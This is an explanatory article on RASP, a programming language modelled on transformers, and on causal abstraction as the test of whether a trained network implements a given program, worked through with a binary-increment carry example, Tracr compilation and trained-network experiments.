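# When does a transformer implement a symbolic program? Causal abstraction as the criterion

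## RASP programs and the question of whether a transformer runs one

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, turns a sequence of symbols into another sequence of the same length. Training sets the network's weights, which can number in the billions. These weights determine what the network does, but it is very hard to read an algorithm off them. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer, so a few lines of RASP can serve as a hypothesis about how a given network computes its output. Causal abstraction is a criterion for when such a hypothesis is true. Roughly, a network implements a program if changing a value inside the network has the same effect as changing the matching value inside the program.

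### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. These are words or pieces of words in a language model, and often single letters or digits in the small networks in this literature. An embedding table assigns each token a vector, and most designs also add information about the token's position. The network then keeps one running vector per position, called the residual stream. Each layer updates this vector by adding to it, so what an early layer contributes usually stays available to later ones.

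Each layer has two parts, the first of which is a set of attention heads that move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for that pair. Softmax turns all the scores for one query into positive weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the vector at the query's position. A position "attends to" the positions that get large weights. When one score is far above the others, nearly all the weight goes to that position, and theorists often idealise this as hard attention, where the highest-scoring position gets all the weight.

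The other part of a layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that acts on the vector at each position separately. It can compute complicated functions of that vector, but it cannot use information from other positions. After the last layer, a final linear map turns each vector into an output. Language models that generate text also use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

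### RASP and its dialects

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP because transformers lacked an abstract model like the one finite-state machines provide for recurrent networks. A RASP program works with sequences that have one value per position, and each intermediate sequence it computes is a program variable. Every program starts with two sequences, which correspond to the embedding. `tokens` is the input itself, and `indices` numbers the positions from 0. On the input "hi", `tokens` is h, i and `indices` is 0, 1.

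Elementwise operations compute each entry of a new sequence from values at the same position in existing sequences. On "hi", `indices + 1` gives 1, 2. These operations correspond to the transformer's MLPs.

A RASP program moves values between positions with two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, which together mirror an attention head. `select` takes a sequence of keys and a sequence of queries, and tests every key against every query using a comparison such as "equals" or "is greater than". It returns a grid of true and false values that marks which positions each position will draw on. This grid corresponds to an attention pattern. `aggregate` takes the grid and a sequence of values and, for each position, averages the values at the positions that position selected. For example, if each position selects itself and everything before it, aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 15,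 20. If a position selects nothing, `aggregate` returns a default value, which the programmer can choose.

RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many times it can repeat a step. Weiss and colleagues give a rule for laying out a program in a transformer. Each `aggregate` becomes an attention head in a layer after the ones that produce its inputs, and each elementwise operation goes into the earliest layer where all its inputs exist. Applying the rule to a program gives a number of layers and heads that should be enough for the task.

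The original RASP language is an imperfect match for real transformers. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) lists three strong assumptions behind it. First, RASP's attention spreads its weight evenly over the selected positions and gives the others exactly zero, while softmax never gives exactly zero. Second, its selectors can use any comparison between two values, while a real attention head can compare them only through dot products. Third, its elementwise operations can be any computable function, on the grounds that a large enough MLP can approximate any continuous function.

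Several dialects of RASP are more restricted but correspond more closely to actual transformers. RASP-L, from Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, includes only operations that a network could plausibly learn. It allows only bounded integers and causal attention, limits arithmetic on positions to comparing them and stepping by one, and adds minimum and maximum as ways to aggregate. B-RASP, from Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, makes every value true or false and lets attention select only the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition. C-RASP, from Yang and Chiang, replaces `select` and `aggregate` with counting how many positions up to the current one meet a condition. This restriction lets its programs compile exactly into softmax transformers for inputs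 of any length.

### Adding 1 to a binary number

A small task shows how the pieces fit. Take a binary number, written with its most significant bit on the left, and add 1 to it. By the method taught in school, one starts at the right, turns each 1 into a 0 and carries, and stops at the first 0, which becomes a 1. So a bit flips exactly when every bit to its right is a 1. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, put this in equations which, for a number with n bits, amount to:

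carry(k) = in(k+1) AND in(k+2) AND … AND in(n)

out(k) = in(k) XOR carry(k)

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. The last bit has no bits to its right, and the AND of no bits is 1 by convention, so the last bit always flips.

The carry looks like a sequential affair, but a transformer can get it in one step by searching for a 0. Strobl, Angluin and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers as Transducers*, do this in three lines of B-RASP. In the original RASP, with the tokens treated as the numbers 0 and 1, a version of their program is:

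```
later_zero = select(indices, indices, >) and select(tokens, 0, ==)
carry      = aggregate(later_zero, 0, default = 1)
out        = 1 if tokens != carry else 0
```

The first line selects, for each position, the later positions that hold a 0. The second averages the constant 0 over whatever the first line selected, which gives 0 if there was anything to select and the default of 1 if there was not. The third is the XOR. On the input 011, which is three, the program runs like this:

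| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| later positions holding a 0 | none | none | none |
| `carry` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `out` | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The result is 100, binary for four. The program works for any number of bits and ignores overflow, so 111 becomes 000. By the layout rule, it needs one layer with one head. The head computes the carry, and the MLP after it computes the XOR.

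Letting every position attend to the whole input, including what lies to its right, is a simplification that keeps the program this short. Under a causal mask, the carry for a bit could not appear at that bit's own position, because it depends on later bits. Lu and colleagues train networks that do have a causal mask, on strings that consist of the number, a separator and then the answer, which the network predicts bit by bit. Each answer position therefore comes after the entire input, but the network needs an extra step to retrieve the matching input bit.

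### Two programs with the same outputs

The carry program has rivals. Here is one that never searches for a 0:

```
later = select(indices, indices, >)
share = aggregate(later, tokens, default = 1)
out   = 1 - tokens if share == 1 else tokens
```

Each position averages all the bits to its right, which gives the share of them that are 1s, and flips its own bit if that share is 1. In exact arithmetic the two programs return the same answer for every binary number of every length. Their insides differ, and the input 010 is enough to show it:

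| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| positions selected by the carry program | right | right | none |
| `carry` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| positions selected by the averaging program | middle and right | right | none |
| `share` | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| `out`, in both | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the left position, one program holds 0 and the other holds 1/2, because they attend to different places. If a trained network adds 1 correctly every time, its correct outputs are equally good evidence for both programs. More test cases would not distinguish the two, though they would help rule out some other rivals, such as an eight-row lookup table that is correct for all three-bit numbers but has no entries for four-bit ones.

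This is common in RASP. A set of teaching slides for the language, also titled *Thinking Like Transformers*, gives two programs for computing the length of the input. One uses two layers to find the position that has no successor and then have every position look up that position's index. The other uses one layer, in which every position attends to all positions, receives a 1 from one of them and a 0 from the rest, and inverts the resulting average of 1/n. Work on finite automata makes the same distinction between computing a result and computing it in a particular way. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that Liu and colleagues studied when a transformer can simulate an automaton in the strong sense of computing its whole sequence of states, not only its final decision to accept or reject.

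### Expressing, compiling and having learned a program

"Transformers can do binary increment with a carry" could mean three things, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Saying that a transformer runs a RASP program could mean that some setting of its weights computes the same function as the program. Yang and colleagues proved that B-RASP programs and masked hard-attention transformers recognise exactly the same sets of strings. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) uses B-RASP to prove that, for some families of languages, a transformer can be exponentially smaller than the smallest equivalent recurrent network and doubly exponentially smaller than the smallest equivalent finite automaton. Neither proof involves any training. Yang and colleagues' theorem also implies that every transformer of their idealised kind has some B-RASP program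 that accepts the same strings, so finding a program that matches a network's outputs is not much of a discovery in itself. The interesting claim is that the network runs this program rather than another program with the same outputs.

It could also mean that someone can build a transformer that runs the program. The compiler presented in *Tracr* (2023) does this for a subset of RASP, writing the weights directly from the code. Because we know which program a compiled transformer runs, it is useful for checking interpretability methods, but it doesn't show what training would have produced.

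Whether a transformer can express a program is a poor predictor of whether a trained transformer runs it. Yang and colleagues point out that some softmax transformers compute parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, but that transformers do not learn it in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained on parity did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training, unless the networks could write out intermediate steps.

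Even when training succeeds, a transformer may not learn the program the researcher had in mind. Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for eight tasks and trained transformers of the size each program required. The best network for each task reached between 96% and 100% accuracy, but the attention patterns fully matched the program's in only one task, a version of counting how often each token occurs. For reversing a string, the second-layer head matched the program perfectly, but the first-layer head favoured the last position, whereas the program's attends evenly to the whole input to compute the length. Sorting departed further from the program, which needs two layers. Networks with only one still averaged 99.0% accuracy, apparently because the alphabet was small enough for the network to count each letter and work out the order from the counts.

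They then trained networks on sorting and two other tasks with an extra penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns. The networks reached over 99% accuracy, with attention patterns similar to the program's. So these networks could implement the intended program, but ordinary training had produced something else. These conclusions rest on comparing attention patterns, which is weaker evidence than it looks, whether the patterns match or differ. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attention weights do not reliably indicate what information flows where, or what effect it has.

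A more indirect argument starts from how networks handle inputs longer than any they trained on. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer tends to succeed at this when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, provided the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that are wrong. Their experiments mostly bear this out. Networks that had learned to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 60 tokens were nearly perfect at 150. In addition with long chains of carries, networks that wrote the answer starting from the least significant digit coped with longer numbers, and networks that wrote it in the usual order did not. The second kind of network needs a much longer RASP-L program, because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the far end. (It did generalise once the training data contained many more long carries.)

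Success at new lengths is evidence that the networks have not simply memorised answers, and it probably reflects something about their internal computation. But it does not show whether a network runs the carry program or the averaging one, since both are short and work at all lengths. Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture phenomenological rather than mechanistic, and they do not claim that the trained weights resemble those of a compiled program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) say in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that several years of theory have shown that transformers can carry out RASP-like computations, but not whether trained ones do so in a form that people can interpret.

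Deciding whether a particular network runs a program requires a definition of "runs this program". Philosophers have long asked the same question about brains. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an early answer, that a physical system implements a computation if its states map onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. A series of objections then convinced many philosophers that this was far too easy to satisfy and that an account needed stricter conditions, for instance on how the parts of the system cause one another to change. Such conditions are hard to check in brains, but in a neural network a researcher can record every internal value, overwrite any of them and rerun the computation, so experiments can provide evidence about whether the network computes a carry.

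## Defining implementation: the program and the network as causal models

Causal abstraction compares a program with a network by describing both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The inputs are the variables that depend on no others. As long as no variable depends on itself, directly or through others, the inputs determine every other value, and running the model means applying the rules in order. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a constant. The other rules stay the same, so the new value can affect only variables downstream.

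### The carry program as a causal model

Lu and colleagues show how to turn a B-RASP program into a causal model. The input symbols become the model's inputs, and each program variable becomes a model variable with value 0 or 1. The line of code that defines a variable becomes the rule for computing its value, and arrows run into the variable from everything that line uses. A line can use only the input and values that earlier lines computed, so the arrows never form a loop and the model always runs.

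A program variable holds one value per position, so for a three-bit number the carry program has three carries and three output bits. With the positions numbered from the left, the rules are:

carry(1) = in(2) AND in(3)

carry(2) = in(3)

carry(3) = 1

out(k) = in(k) XOR carry(k), for k = 1, 2 and 3

On the input 011, all three carries are 1 and the output is 100. If we intervene by setting carry(1) to 0, the leftmost output bit becomes 0 XOR 0, which is 0, and nothing else changes, so the output is 000. This is arithmetically wrong, but it gives us a useful prediction about any network that runs this program. Setting whatever holds the network's leftmost carry to the value for "no carry" should make it output 000.

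Interventions can separate programs that no amount of recording would. In the school method, each carry depends on the carry to its right: carry(k) = in(k+1) AND carry(k+1), starting from a carry of 1 at the last bit. On every input, this gives exactly the same carries as the rules above, as well as the same outputs. But set carry(2) to 0 on the input 011, and the two models come apart:

| | carry(1) | carry(2) | carry(3) | output |
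|---|---|---|---|---|
| each carry computed from the input bits | 1 | 0 (set) | 1 | 110 |
| each carry computed from the next carry | 0 | 0 (set) | 1 | 010 |

A researcher who only watched the values could never tell which model was right.

### The network as a causal model

A neural network is already a causal model. Its variables are its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, and its weights determine the rules. Intervening means pausing the computation, overwriting some activations, and letting the computation continue.

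The difficulty is that the network's causal model is much larger than the program's. For 16-bit numbers, Lu and colleagues use a two-layer transformer whose residual stream has 128 coordinates at each of 33 positions. The residual stream after each attention step and each MLP alone gives almost 17,000 variables. Their version of the carry program has 48 variables, three for each of the 16 output bits.

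*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) points out that, in a sense, we already know every causal fact about a network at this level, because we have all the weights and can compute anything we like from them. But we lack a description that a person can follow. So the question is whether the model with 48 variables accurately summarizes the one with 17,000.

### Matching interventions

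The most general answer in this literature is a condition called exact transformation. Write L for the low-level model (the network) and H for the high-level model (the program). The condition is:

`τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))`

`i` is an intervention on the network, and `L_i` is the network with that intervention in place. `Run` gives the values of all the variables after a model runs. τ (tau) translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the program, and ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the program. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω translates.

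Suppose we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into a state of the program. We must get the same state if we instead translate the intervention, apply it to the program, and run the program.

Suppose one neuron appears to hold the leftmost carry, with an activation of 2 for a carry and −1 for no carry. We give the network the input 011 and set the neuron to −1. The matching intervention on the program sets carry(1) to 0, which makes the program return 000. If the network also returns 000, it meets the condition for this intervention. If it still returns 100, the neuron merely correlates with the carry, and the network does not use it to produce the answer.

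Geiger, Harding and Icard treat giving a model an input as an intervention that sets the input variables. A network that meets the condition for all such interventions therefore gives the same output as the program on every input.

Exact transformation lets the analyst choose τ and ω separately. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that this makes the definition far too broad. They show that it can relate models most people would consider significantly different, because a convenient choice of ω can hide differences in what the interventions do. They also object that, in models with probabilities, a convenient choice of distribution can hide differences. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) likewise calls the notion arguably too flexible and works with a stricter one. Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in steps, first by having τ determine ω, and then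 by also requiring every intervention on the high-level model to have a low-level counterpart. Their strictest definition is constructive abstraction.

### A separate group of neurons for each variable

In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and no two groups overlap. Each group has a function that translates its values into a value of the high-level variable. The abstraction ignores any low-level variables that belong to no group. The groups and their functions determine τ and ω. τ applies every function to its group, and ω turns an intervention that sets whole groups into one that sets the corresponding high-level variables. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the low-level one if this τ and ω satisfy the equation.

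Beckers and Halpern illustrate the issue with an election. The low-level model has 99 voters, two advertisements that may or may not run, and the total vote. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone within a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. The high-level model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with the three group totals and the total vote with the winner. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models. Forcing the third voter to vote yes has no high-level counterpart, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 votes. Setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting the group's total, regardless of which members vote yes.

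Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small neural network by hand as an example. It takes two pairs of inputs and outputs yes if the inputs are equal in both pairs or in neither. The program checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. In the network, one hidden neuron computes the first input minus the second, with negative results replaced by 0, and its neighbour computes the second minus the first in the same way. Both neurons are 0 when the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. These two neurons form the group for the program variable "the first pair is equal", and the group's function checks whether their activations are the same. Another two neurons do the same for the second pair. The next layer's four neurons belong to no group.

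Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any constructive abstraction amounts to three simplifications of the low-level model: dropping some variables, merging others into one, and merging values that make no difference. This is roughly what we would hope "the network runs this program" means, since the program omits some details of the network but everything in the program is present in the network.

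Requiring separate groups lets an analyst set one program variable and leave the rest alone. It also rules out some abstractions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that meet Beckers and Halpern's next strictest definition, strong abstraction, but have no such grouping.

### Changing coordinates first

Trained networks often fail this demand for a reason that seems superficial. Imagine a network that has retrieved the input bit for some position and computed the carry there, and that stores them in two neurons as follows:

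A = carry + bit

B = carry − bit

The network encodes both values, and later layers can easily use them, since the carry is (A + B)/2 and the bit is (A − B)/2. But the two values can't each be assigned a separate group of neurons. When A is 1, the carry could be 0 or 1, and the same is true when B is 0. Determining the carry therefore requires both neurons, which leaves none for the bit.

The solution is to describe the same network with different variables. If we replace A and B with their half-sum and half-difference, each new variable holds exactly one of the program's values. Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a redescription a translation. It must be reversible, so that no information about the network's state is lost.

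To set the carry to 1 and leave the bit unchanged, an intervention must set A to 1 + bit and B to 1 − bit, which depend on the input. It therefore replaces the rules for A and B with new rules, whereas an ordinary intervention would fix A and B at constants. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the theory of causal abstraction to cover changes of this kind. They require that, as with ordinary interventions, the order of interventions on different variables makes no difference and a later intervention on the same variable cancels an earlier one.

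This leads to Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition of implementation:

A network implements a program if the program is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network, where the translation comes from a suitable class C.

The class C determines which parts of the network can correspond to a program variable. If C contains only the translation that changes nothing, every program variable needs its own neurons, which is one way to make a direct mapping precise. If C contains all rotations of a layer's activations, a program variable can correspond to a direction involving many neurons, as in the example of A and B. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that much interpretability research on language models assumes that linear translations like these are enough. The definition also allows C to contain every reversible function, however complicated.

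More permissive classes allow some odd cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard show this with a circuit of equality tests, and the same construction works for adding 1. Suppose a network has two variables for each answer bit, with b copying the corresponding input bit and y holding the answer, which the network gets from an enormous lookup table covering every possible input. The network outputs y and appears to have no carry.

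We can translate the pair (b, y) into (b, b XOR y), which is reversible because XORing with b again recovers y. The new variable, b XOR y, always equals the carry, since the correct answer is the input bit XOR the carry. Setting it to 1 means replacing the lookup table's rule for y with "the opposite of b", so the output is the flipped input bit, as the program predicts. If C includes this translation, the lookup table implements the carry program.

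Many people would say that such a network does not really implement the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that it does in a minimal sense, because we can use the translation to control the network in the program's terms. They think the opposing intuition comes from a different standard, that a good explanation should help predict what the network does in new situations. If C is unrestricted, even this minimal sense of implementation is nearly empty.

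### Which parts of the program have to match

The definition takes a causal model of the program as given, but a program can have more than one. The carry program, for example, has several versions with different variables. Strobl and colleagues include a variable called `not`, which holds the inverted input, and take each output bit from `not` if there is a carry and from the input otherwise. Lu and colleagues omit `not` but include a variable for the retrieved input bit. The RASP version in the previous section has neither variable.

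These seemingly stylistic differences can change whether a network counts as implementing the program. In Strobl and colleagues' version, changing `not` at some position affects the output only if there is a carry there. A network might instead keep a single copy of each input bit and flip it when there is a carry. Changing that copy always affects the output, so nothing in the network behaves like `not`. The network therefore implements Lu and colleagues' version of the program but not Strobl and colleagues'.

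Leaving variables out of a program makes the claim easier to satisfy. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, prove that abstractions compose, so if one model abstracts a second and the second abstracts a third, the first also abstracts the third. Dropping an intermediate variable from a program is itself an abstraction. A network that implements a detailed program therefore also implements every version with some intermediate variables removed, but a network that implements one of those versions may not implement the detailed program. Removing all the intermediate variables leaves only the inputs and outputs, and any network that gives the right answers then counts as an implementation.

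In practice, the most important omission concerns attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the two kinds of line that a B-RASP program can contain. A position-wise line combines values at a single position. An attention line has a mask that limits where to look, a score that determines what to look for, a value to return from the position it finds, and a default to return if it finds nothing. For the carry, the mask allows only positions to the right, the score matches a 0, the value is 0, and the default is 1.

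Lu and colleagues' rule gives this entire line a single variable, which holds only the result. The selector, which records which position the program read from and the value it read, has no variable. They also write the carry directly as the AND of all the later bits and classify it as a pointwise operation for an MLP. In B-RASP, however, a position-wise line cannot read bits from other positions. In a real transformer, some attention head has to fetch information about those bits before an MLP can combine it, and their causal model doesn't specify how.

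The averaging program from the previous section, which flips a bit if the share of 1s among the later bits is 1, shows the drawback of this. We can treat it as the low-level model and translate a share of 1 into a carry of 1, and any smaller share into a carry of 0.

On every input, the translated share equals the carry, and interventions on the two also match. Setting a share to 1 flips the bit at that position, as setting the carry to 1 does in the carry program. Setting the share to 0 or 1/2 leaves the bit unchanged, as setting the carry to 0 does. So the carry program, without its selector, is a constructive abstraction of the averaging program. Under this definition, a network that averages would count as running the carry program, so no experiment could show that it doesn't.

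If the selector is instead a variable that has to correspond to a head's attention weights, the averaging program no longer qualifies. Its leftmost position attends equally to both later positions on both 010 and 011, while the carry program's leftmost position selects the last bit on 010 and nothing on 011. No function of the averaging program's attention weights could recover this difference.

The selector must correspond to attention weights in particular. If any activations were allowed, an analyst could choose each later position's contribution to the average, which is its weight multiplied by its bit. This contribution is 0 exactly when the bit is 0, so it shows where the 0s are. Changing it also has the right effect, because the average falls below 1 as soon as any contribution drops to 0. The averaging program would then pass again. To claim that a network searches for 0s, one therefore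 has to include the selector as a variable and specify what kind of component it corresponds to.

But requiring the exact position to match can be too strict. Strobl and colleagues' program looks for the rightmost 0, but it returns the same value whichever 0 it finds, so looking for the nearest 0 or attending equally to all of them would work just as well. Under the strict requirement, these are three different programs, and a softmax head would implement none of them exactly, because it always gives some weight to every position it can attend to. We could relax the selector to record only whether the search found a 0, but then it would hold the same information as the carry, and requiring it to match would add nothing.

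Probably no single level of detail is right for all purposes. The version without selectors is enough to predict how a network responds when someone changes its carry. The selector could matter a lot for predicting when the network will fail on long inputs. An average of fifty 1s and one 0 is very close to 1, and a network with limited precision might not distinguish it from 1, whereas a head that attends strongly to a 0 would not have this problem. The claim that a network implements the carry program is incomplete until one says which variables it covers.

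### Which interventions count, and how much error is acceptable

The definition applies to every intervention that ω covers, and the theories differ on how many it should cover. Beckers and Halpern translate every possible low-level state. In a network, these would include states that never occur, such as a neuron at 1,000 when its activations normally range from −1 to 2. It is hard to say what carry value an activation of 1,000 would represent, and a network could easily stop following the program at such values even if it runs the program perfectly on all real inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow the translation to be undefined for some states.

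Lorenz and Tull define a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, which is limited to values that the network produces on some input. This is much closer to what researchers can test, since they can copy such values from one run of the network into another. The copied values can still form combinations that no single input would produce.

Constructive abstraction also covers interventions on any number of program variables at once, and it requires both the output and the other program variables to take the predicted values. Experiments usually check less than this. Lu and colleagues, for instance, intervene on one variable at a time and check only the output. Lorenz and Tull also propose a stronger relation, in which each rule of the program must correspond to a part of the network that carries it out. They leave open how often real abstractions would satisfy it.

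Finally, a trained network is unlikely to match a program exactly, so the analyst has to decide how much error to accept. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* judges a program by its largest error over all interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues let the analyst choose how to score the difference between two states, what probability to give each intervention, and how to summarise the scores, such as by averaging them. Lu and colleagues use an average, and accept a variable if the network's output agrees with the program's prediction in more than 95% of interventions.

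An average can hide a systematic difference. Consider a program that decides whether to carry by checking only the next five bits, or fewer near the end of the number. It errs only when those five bits are all 1s and there is a 0 further along. In random numbers, this happens at any given position less than one time in 32, so the program's carries are right more than 96.8% of the time. A network running this program would meet a 95% threshold for the full carry program on random inputs, but it would give some wrong answers, such as turning 0111110 into 1111111. Lu and colleagues' transformers made no such mistakes on held-out numbers. High agreement under intervention is therefore more convincing when the network also gets every answer right.

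Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network that follows a simple program except on one input, where it gives the wrong answer. A longer program with a special exception for that input would match the network perfectly, so if implementation requires perfect agreement, the network implements the longer program. They suggest that the simple program may still be the better explanation, partly because it lets us say that the network made a mistake, whereas the longer program treats the wrong answer as the correct output.

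## Mapping each operation to a particular head or layer

Under the strictest reading of "this transformer runs this RASP program", every operation has its own part of the network. Each pair of `select` and `aggregate` is one attention head, each elementwise operation is one MLP or a group of its neurons, and these parts follow the program's order. In this direct mapping, every program variable also has its own neurons. Where such a mapping holds, a researcher could delete the head that finds the carry in an addition program and know which line of the program they had removed.

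### A network built to match its program

The Tracr compiler produces networks for which a direct mapping holds by construction. It first traces the program into a graph, with a node for each operation and arrows to the operations that use its result. It then lists the values each variable could take, which is possible because the alphabet and the maximum input length are finite. Next it translates each node separately into an MLP or an attention head, and assigns these to layers so that each part's inputs are computed before it runs. It connects the parts through the residual stream, where each variable has coordinates that no other variable uses in any layer. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

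The carry program needs a small change first. Its selector combines two conditions, "is later" and "holds a 0", and the compiler accepts only selectors that compare one key variable with one query variable. We can get round this with a new variable that holds a position's index if there is a 0 there, and −1 otherwise:

```
zero_at    = indices if tokens == 0 else -1
later_zero = select(zero_at, indices, >)
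carry      = aggregate(later_zero, 0, default = 1)
out        = 1 if tokens != carry else 0
```

No index is below −1, so the selector still picks exactly the later 0s. We can now follow the compiler's steps by hand for three-bit numbers.

In the graph, `zero_at` depends on `tokens` and `indices`, `carry` depends on `zero_at` and `indices`, and `out` depends on `tokens` and `carry`. The compiler can store a variable as a category, with one coordinate for each possible value, or as a number in a single coordinate. Stored as a category, `zero_at` takes up four coordinates, one each for −1, 0, 1 and 2. `carry` is an average, so it is stored as a number in one coordinate.

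The first MLP is a lookup table that turns a bit and an index into `zero_at`. The next head's query and key matrices together encode another table, with a row for each index and a column for each value of `zero_at`. An entry is 1 if the column's value is greater than the row's and 0 otherwise. The score for a pair of positions is the matching entry. This lets a head apply any comparison using dot products, but it requires one coordinate per value. The compiler multiplies the scores by 100, so softmax gives equal weight to the selected positions and almost none to the rest.

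The last bit has no later 0s to select, but softmax weights always sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. The compiler therefore puts a special token in front of every input and gives it a score of 1/2. That is below the 1 of a selected position and above the 0 of an unselected one, so the head attends to the special token only if nothing else qualifies. To produce the default of 1, the head can average a value that is 1 at the special token and 0 everywhere else. The final MLP computes the XOR. On the input 010, the network runs like this:

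| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `zero_at`, from the first MLP | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| where the head attends | right | right | special token |
| `carry`, from the head | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `out`, from the second MLP | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each layer of a transformer begins with attention, and here the head depends on an MLP's output. The attention in the first layer therefore does nothing, and the search for a 0 happens in the second. Under Weiss and colleagues' layout rule, the original version of the program needed only one layer, and an appendix to *Tracr* shows how to do this. A single head can apply both conditions by adding their scores, which gives 2 only where both hold, and the special token then gets a score of 3/2. (The compiler does not use this method, which fails for some other combinations, such as "or".) So there are at least two ways to build the carry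 program, with the search in a different layer in each.

Both networks pass the causal test from the previous section. If we overwrite a carry as soon as the head has written it, the output changes just as the program predicts.

Compiled weights are regular enough that another network can often recover an equivalent program from them. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, compiled about 533,000 random programs and trained a transformer to recover each program from its weights. On new examples, 73% of its answers were functionally equivalent to the original program, though only 26% matched it line for line. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that different programs may compile to the same weights. In one example, two programs differ only in whether they take the absolute value of a count or replace negative counts with 0. Counts are never negative, so a lookup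 table that covers only possible counts would be the same for both.

### The size of trained networks

If the mapping is direct, networks that were trained rather than compiled should also need as many layers and heads as the layout rule gives for the program they run.

To test this, Weiss and colleagues trained not only transformers of the size each program called for but also smaller ones, with one head fewer per layer or one layer fewer. They also tried removing a layer while doubling the heads in those that remained, to check that any loss came from the missing depth and not from having fewer heads in total. The average test accuracies, in percent, were:

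| Task | Layers, heads per layer | At that size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads | One head fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 2, 1 | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Count each token's occurrences | 1, 2 | 99.9 | – | – | 91.9 |
| Count the distinct tokens that are equally common | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 | 73.5 |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 | – |
| List tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
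| Check brackets of one type | 2, 1 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 | – |
| Check brackets of two types | 3, 1 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.1 | – |

Reversal fits the prediction well, since the smaller networks mostly failed. Sorting does not fit at all, and the bracket tasks lost only 1 to 6 points.

Even a large drop shows that the task is hard to learn with fewer parts, but it doesn't show how a full-size network uses the parts it has. For reversal, removing a layer was disastrous, yet the first head's attention pattern in the full-size network differed from the program's.

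### Forcing the mapping during training

Another approach is to change the architecture so that the network is always a readable program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) and called the resulting networks Transformer Programs. The residual stream of a Transformer Program is a list of named variables with separate coordinates, and every head and MLP adds one new variable. A head reads one variable for its keys, one for its queries and one for its values. A table pairs each query value with a single key value, and the head attends to the nearest matching position, or to the first token if none matches. Some heads instead sum a number over all matching positions, which allows counting. An MLP is a lookup table with two inputs.

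These rules are stricter than RASP's. The search in the carry program above could not be one of these heads, because the leftmost position has to accept a 0 at any later index, and the table allows it only one such index.

The choice of which variable a head reads is discrete, but gradient descent works by gradual adjustment, so a head can receive a blend of several variables during training. A temperature setting falls from 3 to 0.01 over training, which pushes each blend towards a single variable. At the end, the researchers keep the most likely option for every choice and convert the network into Python code that gives the same outputs.

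On short inputs, the best Transformer Programs got more than 99% of output tokens right in five of the seven tasks, 98.4% in counting equally common tokens and 75.7% in listing tokens by frequency. When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the maximum input length and the alphabet size from 8 to 16, accuracy fell for standard transformers and much further for Transformer Programs, with a gap of more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The constraints do not always hurt performance. In finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text, the best Transformer Program scored 76.1 on F1 (which penalises both missed names and false alarms), against 70.5 for the best standard transformer.

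The resulting programs were quite unlike the ones people write. For sorting and reversal, the best networks had three layers with eight heads each, whereas RASP needs two layers with one head each. One head in a sorting program attends to a 1 at early positions and a 4 at later ones, and finding that digit makes it a more likely output at that position. This heuristic happens to work on short inputs.

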